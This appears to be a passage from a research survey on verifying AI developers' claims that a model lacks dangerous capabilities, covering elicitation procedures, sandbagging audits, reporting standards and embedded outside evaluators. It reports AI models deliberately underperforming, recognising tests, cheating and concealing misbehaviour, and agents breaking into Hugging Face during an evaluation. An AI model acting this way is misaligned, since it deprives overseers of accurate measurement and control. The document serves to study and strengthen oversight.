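| GPT-5, hacking | XBOW used its own agent and live targets | Nearly twice as many break-ins as with other models | None: XBOW did not apply OpenAI's threshold |
| GPT-5, AI research and biology | METR and SecureBio ran their own tests | Broadly in line with OpenAI's results | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey and other evidence | No new score | None, but METR found the evidence inadequate |
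| Claude Mythos Preview | Epoch AI combined public results | Large advance in exploiting flaws, unclear advance in finding them | None: mostly supported Anthropic's concern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR scored cheating in three ways | From 11 to more than 270 hours | None: METR agreed that it was below Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI built a harder network | Success in every completed run | None: consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra |
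| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI compared it with rival models | Well behind the leaders, but one full network takeover | No developer verdict compared |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking | METR and CAISI compared them with rival models | Level with or behind existing models | No developer verdict compared |

No outsider's result in these cases put a model over a threshold that its developer had said it was below. This offers limited reassurance, because developers had rarely said what score would count as crossing the threshold. XBOW could have tripled its results and still not shown that GPT-5 was High, because OpenAI had not published a score that would count as High.

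Counting the rows is also not a reliable way to estimate how often developers understate their models' capabilities, because people are more likely to publish a surprising disagreement than a confirmation. Suppose outsiders retest 100 models and find a much higher score for 20 of them. If they publish 80% of the surprising results and 20% of the others, readers will see 16 of each. Half of the published results will suggest understatement, although the real rate is one in five.

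Commissioned tests may be biased in the other direction. Irregular's findings on GPT-5 appeared in OpenAI's own system card, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. People outside these arrangements don't know how many unfavourable results have stayed private, so they can't tell whether the two biases cancel out.

Agreement between a developer and an outsider is also hard to interpret, because an outsider who repeats the developer's test with a similar scaffold and budget will probably miss the same abilities. OpenAI and Irregular both saw limited hacking ability in GPT-5, but a company using a very different agent, built specifically for hacking, got stronger results from the model. To estimate reliably how often developers understate their models' abilities, outsiders would have to choose the models in advance, put serious effort into eliciting each one's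 abilities, and publish every result.

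## How to check a claim that an ability is absent

A reviewer can often learn more from how a model failed than from a second low score. A refusal is much weaker evidence of a model's limits than a run in which it tried several approaches and got stuck. METR's published elicitation guidelines turn this idea into a procedure. METR calls them informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

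### From practice tasks to a final score

The evaluators first divide their tasks into a practice set and a test set. At a minimum, they give the model some training in following instructions and using tools, room to reason, a command line, and a way to keep track of a long task. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use whichever does best. Then they run the practice tasks, read the transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did), and work out why each failure happened.

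METR sorts failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluators do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses; it submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of tokens left; the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Repair it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it count as a failure in the final test |
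| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either repair it everywhere or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |

An attentive person with no expertise in the subject can usually spot and correct a spurious failure, which tends to recur in the same form. For example, a line in the prompt may fix the problem if a model always underestimates how hard its tasks are, but a model that overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates others probably has a real weakness.

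The evaluators make their repairs, rerun the practice tasks and look at what still goes wrong. METR lets them stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major kinds of failure, or at least with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.

The evaluators then move to the test tasks, which nobody has used for tuning. If they tuned on these tasks, they could raise the score by adding task-specific hints to the prompt, and the result would overstate what the model can do on other tasks. They still fix spurious failures, such as refusals and software crashes, because those fixes should work on any task. They can rerun the task, fix the problem mid-run, or count the run as a success.

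A reviewer who took no part in the test can check all this from the transcripts. Every failed run should come with an explanation, and the reviewer can judge whether the explanation fits. Some patterns should make the reviewer suspicious:

- The model fails many of the easiest tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- Its scores on one task jump around, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- It does much better on the practice tasks than on the test tasks, so the evaluators may have fitted their methods too closely to the practice set.
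- The score fell after the evaluators excluded or reran some of the runs. METR treats a significant fall as evidence of gaming.

METR acknowledges that the procedure can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's abilities if they mistake real failures for spurious ones. A careful reviewer therefore reads the successes as well as the failures.

METR now uses a version of this procedure to measure models' time horizons. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small practice set before starting the main runs. The process typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some outside testers now get with a model before its release.

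### Adding a safety margin

Even a well-elicited score measures the model only as it was on the day of the test. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) recommends adjusting the score for later improvements before comparing it with the threshold.

The size of the margin depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. If the model will stay on the company's servers and be tested again in six months, the margin has to cover better prompts and tools that might appear before then. If anyone can download the model, the margin has to cover whatever other people might achieve by training the model further. A developer that plans to train a larger version needs to allow for the extra ability that comes with size.

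There isn't much evidence on how big the margin should be. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, METR's own work raised the score by a statistically insignificant eight points, which might suggest a margin of about ten. But METR (2024) warned that it had chosen some tasks because a similar model could already do a few of them, which may have inflated the differences between agents. A ten-point margin would also have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose hacking score rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold.

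Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's score dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is large enough. Others can check both statements later by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the model's projected abilities with what it turns out to do. If a developer published such comparisons for its old models, reviewers would have a much better reason to trust its margin for the next one.

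### An invented example

Suppose a developer has said that it will treat a model as dangerous if the model completes at least 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. The developer runs 20 tasks once each, and the model completes 2. The system card reports a score of 10%, far below the threshold.

A reviewer reads the transcripts of the 18 failures. In 11 of them, the model worked hard on the task and got stuck. In the other seven, it refused three times, wrote commands in a format the scaffold couldn't read twice, and stopped early with most of its token budget left twice. The developer works out fixes on separate practice tasks and reruns the seven, and the model completes them all. Its score is now 9 out of 20, or 45%. Adding a margin of 10 points for later improvement brings it to 55%, which is over the threshold.

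This result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can reverse it.

| Assumption | Score | Score with margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 10% | 20% | Below |
| All seven reruns succeed | 45% | 55% | Above |
| Six of the seven succeed | 40% | 50% | At the threshold |
| Five of the seven succeed | 35% | 45% | Below |
| The reruns succeed as often as the 13 runs that needed no repair | About 15% | About 25% | Below |
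| All seven succeed, but the margin is 4 points | 45% | 49% | Below |
| All seven succeed, and so does an eighth that the reviewer had first classed as a real failure | 50% | 60% | At the threshold even without a margin |

The most important assumption is that the repaired runs succeed. In the 13 runs that needed no repair, the model completed 2 tasks, or 15%. If the seven tasks that needed repair were equally hard, only about one rerun would probably succeed. Counting spurious failures as successes without rerunning them, as METR allows, would therefore greatly overestimate the model's ability here.

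Seven successes out of seven would also need an explanation. The model may have refused the tasks it was best at, or the repairs may have given it hints. If the model stopped early because it was stuck, the rerun gave it a second attempt it didn't get on the other tasks. The reviewer should read the seven new transcripts before any others.

A model can also score below the threshold by chance. With 9 successes in 20, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 23% to 68%, so the test can't show that the rate is below 50%, even with no margin. Under METR's protocol, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above it. The developer also has to correct for checking repeatedly, since the first favourable result will sometimes be luck.

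If the true rate were 45%, it would take about 380 runs to bring the top of the interval below 50%. Once the developer adds the 10-point margin, no number of runs would be enough.

A reviewer who has the transcripts but can't get the reruns can't tell whether this model is over the threshold, only that the 10% in the system card is no basis for ruling it out.

### What people could extract and what might come out in use

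The repairs in this example help show how much someone could get out of the model if they worked at it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this a human-bounding result. It distinguishes this from a generalization-bounding result, which puts an upper limit on what the model might do if an input in real use triggers an ability that it didn't show in testing.

To set an upper bound on what attackers could do, the developer has a team of testers stand in for them and compares the two groups' skills and numbers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and are probably more skilled. The contractors can't outdo everyone who publishes ways to improve AI models, but they can use whatever those people publish, as a terrorist would. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve,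 if the model has stayed on its servers.

This comparison doesn't help with unexpected behaviour in use, because there may be no attacker. A model that writes software inside a company might come across a situation unlike any test and do something it had never done for the testers. The developer therefore needs an argument about the model itself, however skilled the testers are.

A developer can support a claim that an ability is absent by listing the reasons why a model might do worse in tests than in use, and showing that none applies. For instance, an aversion to harmful tasks will usually show up while the developer is training a helpful-only version, and the training will remove it. But a model that held back only on the few most important tests might never do so during that training.

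The developer can also train the model directly on the dangerous task, but this check can also miss an ability. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training may not stop it from holding back.

Human examples can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On METR's RE-Bench problems, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that used its own methods, and the evaluators would mistake the lower score for the limit of the model's ability.

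### Hiding an ability to test the method

Evaluators normally can't tell whether an elicitation method has brought out everything a model can do. If a method raises a model's score from 20% to 40%, the model might still be able to score higher. But researchers can test the method by hiding an ability they know the model has and seeing whether the method recovers it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models (now very old) to give their best answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the models' performance without using the password, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

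Training on correct examples worked very well. A single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the model had to write a long answer, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others. But when the examples came from a weaker model that made many mistakes, the trained model often stayed well below its true level, however many examples the researchers used.

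The researchers also tried training the model without examples, by rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked badly in mathematics. There, the model was imitating a model that was very poor at the subject, so it rarely gave a correct answer that could be rewarded. An evaluator in that position could train the model for a long time, see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the ability was absent.

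Greenblatt and colleagues did not make their models resist elicitation, and an ability locked behind a simple password may be easier to recover than one a model hides for reasons of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could. One team prepared five models, some with hidden abilities and some harmless decoys that behaved oddly. Another team had to tell them apart.

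The second team spent up to 160 hours studying transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity, and classified one model out of five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. Training on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team couldn't treat a higher score as proof that a model had been holding back.

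Whether a model was hiding an ability or just needed to see an example matters less to a reviewer checking a claim that the ability is absent. If training on an example raises the model's score from 30% to 60%, the developer should compare 60% with the threshold in either case. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, though they studied only ten models, and the ones with hidden abilities in the main game all derived from the same original model. The training also requires someone who can write a correct answer, and there may be no such person if the model's abilities exceed those of human experts.

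The hidden-ability models used in this research have been a weak point. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier models' secrets were so easy to extract that a method's success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on a more capable model. METR suggests that evaluators try their procedure on a password-locked model. Failure there would be more informative than success, because a procedure that can't recover an ability known to be present gives no support to a claim that an ability is absent.

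### When a model fails on purpose

Deliberate underperformance undermines the whole procedure, because a model that hides an ability can produce failures that look real. A reviewer reading the transcripts would see what looks like a model struggling with a difficult idea, and would correctly follow METR's rules by leaving the failure in the score.

Deliberate failure can make a negative result much weaker evidence, even if such failure is fairly unlikely. If there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, a negative result from a test that would reveal it nine times in ten lowers that chance to about 4%. If there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hide it in a way the evaluators couldn't undo, the test would reveal it only 72% of the time, and a negative result would lower the chance only to about 11% (0.084 / (0.084 + 0.70)). Even a test that always revealed the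 ability in models that tried their best would leave the chance at about 8%.

Running the test more often doesn't help, because a model that fails on purpose will keep failing for the same reason. A hundred failures in a row normally suggest a success rate of no more than 3%, but only if the model behaves in real use as it does in the test.

Redwood Research suggests looking for unexpected drops in the trend from one model to the next, and for models that fail easy tasks but pass harder ones. These signs may expose a model that holds back on a few tasks. If a model holds back on many, developers who want it to be useful are likely to train the habit out of it. The signs help only where reviewers know what pattern to expect. Redwood Research also thought that the models it was writing about could not yet underperform in such a targeted way. This is much less reassuring now that other studies,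 cited by Taylor and colleagues, have shown that frontier models already had many of the abilities required.

Reviewers can also look at the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about its practices gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. This evidence depends on the developer sharing the reasoning and answering the questions honestly. The reasoning must also accurately reflect why the model acted as it did.

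GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR (2026) found this somewhat reassuring because it thought OpenAI would then be more likely to notice something worse. It credited the company with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training the model to make its reasoning look better. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

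### When the tasks are too easy

The procedure also needs tasks that the model fails. METR's 2024 protocol included a very cautious rule of thumb that a model with a measured time horizon of less than an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. By August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was over two hours, so developers needed harder tests to support the same kind of claim.

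In June 2026, METR tried to quickly establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some in AI research (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR concluded that these tasks could not show the limit of the model's abilities, and that it would have to build more hard tasks to find that limit through testing alone.

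A safety margin can't make up for a test that the model has outgrown. An evaluator who measures a time horizon of five hours can add a few more hours to allow for later improvement, but an outgrown test gives only a minimum, and there is no way to know how far above it the model is.

METR fell back on other evidence. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic suggested the same. METR had also seen Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research problem, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

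That judgement seems reasonable, but it is much less secure than a measured limit. A reviewer relying on the trend would miss an unusually large jump, which is what they most need to catch. Nor can a reviewer tell from a few observed weaknesses how often they would spoil a real project, or whether a better scaffold would correct them. METR itself said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer. Even with extensive private data on Anthropic's mid-July models, METR later thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

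Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

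These failures restore some of the room for measurement that METR had lost, but they are harder to check than failures on hacking tasks. Software can't reliably tell a good research idea from a bad one, so evaluators can't easily train a model on thousands of attempts to see whether its judgement improves. The elicitation gap behind a low score on such a task may therefore be larger than the gap behind the same score in programming.

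## What an outside reviewer must be given

A system card usually contains scores and a short account of how the developer got them. To check whether those scores hide an ability, a reviewer needs material that developers mostly don't share, and the material needed is different for each choice in the design of a test.

| The developer's choice | How it can hide an ability | What a reviewer needs |
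|---|---|---|
| Tasks | They leave out a harm, or no model could pass them | Sample tasks with answers, and a list of every test the developer ran |
| Version of the model | It refuses, or it has had no training on the dangerous work | A helpful-only version, and permission to fine-tune it |
| Scaffold and tools | The model can't run programs or correct its mistakes | The developer's scaffold and prompts, so that someone else can try to improve on them |
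| Attempts and token budget | The test stops while the score is still rising | The number of attempts, and scores at several budgets |
| Scoring | Refusals, crashes and grading errors count as failures | The raw result of every run, with full transcripts |
| Threshold | The developer decides what the score means after seeing it | A dated copy of the threshold from before the test |

Publishing some of this information, such as the number of attempts or the threshold, carries little risk. But a developer can't safely publish a helpful-only model or a full set of bioweapons questions, so a reviewer has to examine those in private.

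Transcripts are much more useful if the reviewer chooses which ones to read. Suppose a model failed 400 runs, and 40 of those failures were refusals or software crashes. A reviewer who reads 30 of the 400 transcripts, chosen at random, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one such failure. If the developer picks the 30, the reviewer may find none.

### What a published report can reveal

In 2025 a group of researchers drew up a checklist for system cards called STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They consulted experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers, so it leaves out uplift trials and red teaming. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

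- **Relevance to the danger.** Which threat does the test bear on, what result would rule the danger in or out, and what does a sample question look like?
- **Construction and grading.** How many questions are there, in what form, who or what graded the answers, and how well did the graders agree?
- **Elicitation.** Which exact version did the developer test, which safeguards were active, and how did the developer try to bring out the model's full ability?
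- **Performance.** What were the scores, how uncertain are they, how many runs were there, and what happened under other conditions?
- **Comparison.** How did people do on the same test, and how did the developer recruit them?
- **Interpretation.** What did the developer conclude, what would have changed its mind, how long did staff have to study the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

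Some details are too sensitive to publish. The developer can still get credit for them if an outside party has seen them and publicly confirms that they are satisfactory.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used STREAM to grade the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which left 23 to compare. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were not met by any.

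The seven items included sample questions, full details of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Without the elicitation details and that statement, a reader can't tell how hard the developer tried to get a high score or whether any score would have worried it.

The analysts gave examples of how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI's system card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. On the harder version, which asks for every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who relied on the system card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI did name the version it had used, and SecureBio, which helped create the test, had not yet recommended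 the harder one, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI was hiding the improvement.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its graph showed steady progress from one product to the next. When the analysts added human experts' scores from other publications, the graph showed that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

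Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's score on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or a plan. One sample question with the pathogen's name removed would have made this clear, and publishing a single question does little to spoil a test.

Developers may hold back elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors. The analysts suggested publishing as much as possible and giving the rest to an independent party, who could confirm that the developer had followed good practice. They also wanted developers to publish in advance examples of results that would signal a higher risk. They did not think this had to be a binding promise, since a developer might later have good reasons to interpret the results differently.

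The analysts graded only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open, and their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. A developer can also meet every criterion with a poor test. If a developer gives the model one attempt and a tiny token budget and reports both, it deserves full credit for disclosure, although the negative result is still very weak evidence. Readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

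### What safety frameworks promise

A reader might hope that a developer's safety framework explains how the developer will run tests and act on the results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

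The area of the grading closest to capability tests covers how much risk a company will accept and how it will measure whether a model exceeds that limit. The median score was 17%. A hypothetical company that combined every company's best practices would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure in the four areas. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

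These grades are for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs. But a hypothetical framework combining the companies' best practices across all four areas would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could have improved a lot by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues thought the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

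### How much METR has seen

Published documents can't settle whether a test was good enough, so it matters what outsiders can see in private. METR has had more access than most. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) both examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. In autumn 2026, METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the terms of that work.

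| | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About ten weeks, August to October 2025 | Three weeks, February to March 2026 | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 |
| Documents and data | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and evidence behind an earlier threshold decision | Unredacted report and a draft internal review | Private Risk Report, and data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI |
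| Questions | A checklist of assumptions, with follow-up questions on five subjects | More than two dozen | About fifteen interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Review before publication | Redaction, and a veto over the whole review | Redaction of anything not already public |

METR has received less when it tested a new model quickly. In June 2026, it had only a little information from Anthropic about Claude Mythos 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

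A developer's answers to private questions can ease some of a reviewer's concerns and raise others. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and called the score an approximate upper bound. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to think that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

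In these projects, METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments rather than trying to beat its scores. This matters when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because a reviewer can read every document and still not know what a better scaffold would achieve. METR found it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 answers. Anthropic had published no results from such scaffolds. METR did not think that success on these tasks would have made the model dangerous, but only a test with a much larger budget could have shown whether the model could do them.

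The same gap came up in the Opus 4.6 review, where METR objected that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about long tasks, and it had not used strong methods such as fine-tuning to test how well the model could conceal what it was doing.

### A checklist of assurances

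Some facts about a model won't show up in any test. If a developer has trained a model to do badly on one dangerous task, an outsider may never find out from the model's answers. METR therefore asks developers to confirm a list of assumptions, with a short explanation of each answer. It did this with OpenAI for GPT-5 and then with Anthropic. The list it gave Anthropic included these:

- No training has silently reduced an ability that matters for a threshold on autonomy or AI research.
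- METR knows about any unusual feature that would greatly affect the model's dangerous abilities, such as a notepad that many copies of the model share.
- The model does not do large amounts of hidden computation between the words it produces.
- Nobody has trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable or punished it for containing thoughts about deception.
- Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and the developer's monitoring would have been likely to notice.
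- METR has enough access and information to get results comparable to the best that the developer has seen.
- The model has no known abilities that depend on tools or settings METR lacks.
- METR can read the model's reasoning in full, not just a summary.

The assurance about comparable results is the most useful one for finding an elicitation gap. If the developer can't give it, the reviewer might have gotten a low score because they had worse tools than the company's own staff.

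A developer's honest answer to a reviewer can still be wrong. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have trusted the models' reasoning more than the evidence justified.

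METR had two ways to catch false answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. But by the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview only one person, who gave no answers that substantially contradicted the company's.

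One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false, interviewing one at random would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, and an employee who knows something awkward may not want to talk about it.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or directly check the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. After the review, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be adequate against a developer trying to game the process, and it expected verification to become more important. The review was therefore good evidence about Anthropic's case only if Anthropic was cooperating in good faith. The correction about training suggests that it was, since the company looked into its own answer and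 reported a less favourable one.

### Testing before the model is finished

A review also depends on when it starts. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late. Apollo Research is an organization that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, and it published its case in September. It gives three reasons:

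- The worst risks of losing control of a model may arise while the developer is using it internally, long before release. For example, the model might interfere with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A test of the model can't show whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses it.
- Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test and behave differently.

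Apollo Research gives the example of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The incident is a strong argument against relying on final tests, but weaker evidence that outside reviewers working inside the company would have prevented the break-in, since they would still have had to be watching that evaluation.

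Most of this argument is about how models behave, while dangerous capability evaluations measure what they can do. A model's abilities don't depend on whether it has been released, so a thorough test of the final version can still support a claim about what customers could do with it. But we can learn little from that test about the months when the developer was already using the model. This matters most for AI research, where the developer is the user who could cause the danger.

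Outside reviewers need enough time with the model. They have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. METR's elicitation work usually takes at least one to two weeks before the main runs begin. A reviewer with five days can run existing tests but has little chance to build a scaffold, find out why the model fails and try again. A reviewer given earlier versions of the model could finish most of this preparation before the final version arrived.

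AISI suggests repeating tests when the risk may have changed, such as when a model overtakes the best earlier models on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training. After release, tests should also be repeated when the developer gives the model a new tool or lets customers fine-tune it, or when outsiders publish a better way to build agents. An old negative result may no longer hold once agents can be built better, even if the model hasn't changed.

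When models can recognize tests, outside reviewers need deeper access as well as earlier access. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings, because a deceptive model that recognized a test could appear harmless. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had also argued that evaluators should do more than send a model text and read its replies. But in the sandbagging experiments by Taylor and colleagues, studying a model's internal activity was far less effective than training it on correct examples. Permission to fine-tune a model is therefore probably more useful for checking a low score than permission to examine its internal workings.

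### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research proposes embedding evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access equivalent to an employee's. The leaders of several frontier companies backed the idea in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

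OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements. Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

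Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen its assessors well. But he pointed out that the pilot did not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The pilot also concentrates on what models try to do, so the assessors may never check whether OpenAI gave a model enough attempts on a hacking test or chose suitable biology questions.

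Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from a developer's safety claims and trying to verify or disprove them. This would suit capability tests well. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't complete a certain kind of attack even with ten times the usual token budget. An embedded team could run that test itself and compare its result with the claim. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

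The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. Apollo Research accepts that developers have much more context on their own models, but argues that an outside group can build up specialist skill in detecting scheming and use it at several companies. The same reasoning applies to elicitation, since a scaffold that works well on one company's model may reveal capabilities that another company has missed in its own.

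### Secrecy and security

Companies also have secrets to protect, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators see this information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Apollo Research similarly proposes that a third party could examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that people can rely so heavily on private review. An auditor normally checks a standardized claim by an accepted method. The study of how AI systems might escape human control lacks both standardized claims and accepted methods, so an auditor's approval would rest largely on judgement that nobody else can examine. She thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but she doesn't think the field can develop safety standards unless the evidence is public.

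Her objection is stronger for some kinds of evidence than others. If a reviewer confirms that a developer ran 100 hacking tasks ten times each with a helpful-only model, readers lose little by not seeing the transcripts. They lose much more by not seeing a staff survey and unpublished examples that the reviewer says make a danger unlikely, because other experts might interpret them differently.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too, since they need to keep some test questions private. If those questions got into a model's training material, its later scores would mean little. Deeper access can make this problem worse, because an evaluator who works on the developer's computers may have to show the developer the questions.

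Security is a more serious objection to handing over a model. A helpful-only version would be valuable to a thief, and a small non-profit may find it harder to protect than a large company would. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

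These incidents are a good reason not to send copies of dangerous models to every qualified reviewer, but they don't justify denying reviewers access altogether. A reviewer can run and fine-tune a model on the developer's own systems without taking a copy away. The drawback is that the developer can then see what the reviewer is doing, and the reviewer needs the developer's permission to continue.

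### Who decides what gets published

An evaluator who spends months inside a company depends on that company in several ways. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to limit this dependence. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their access and the terms of their work. They also said that an evaluator should not be owned or governed by an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Each company, in their view, should bring in several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

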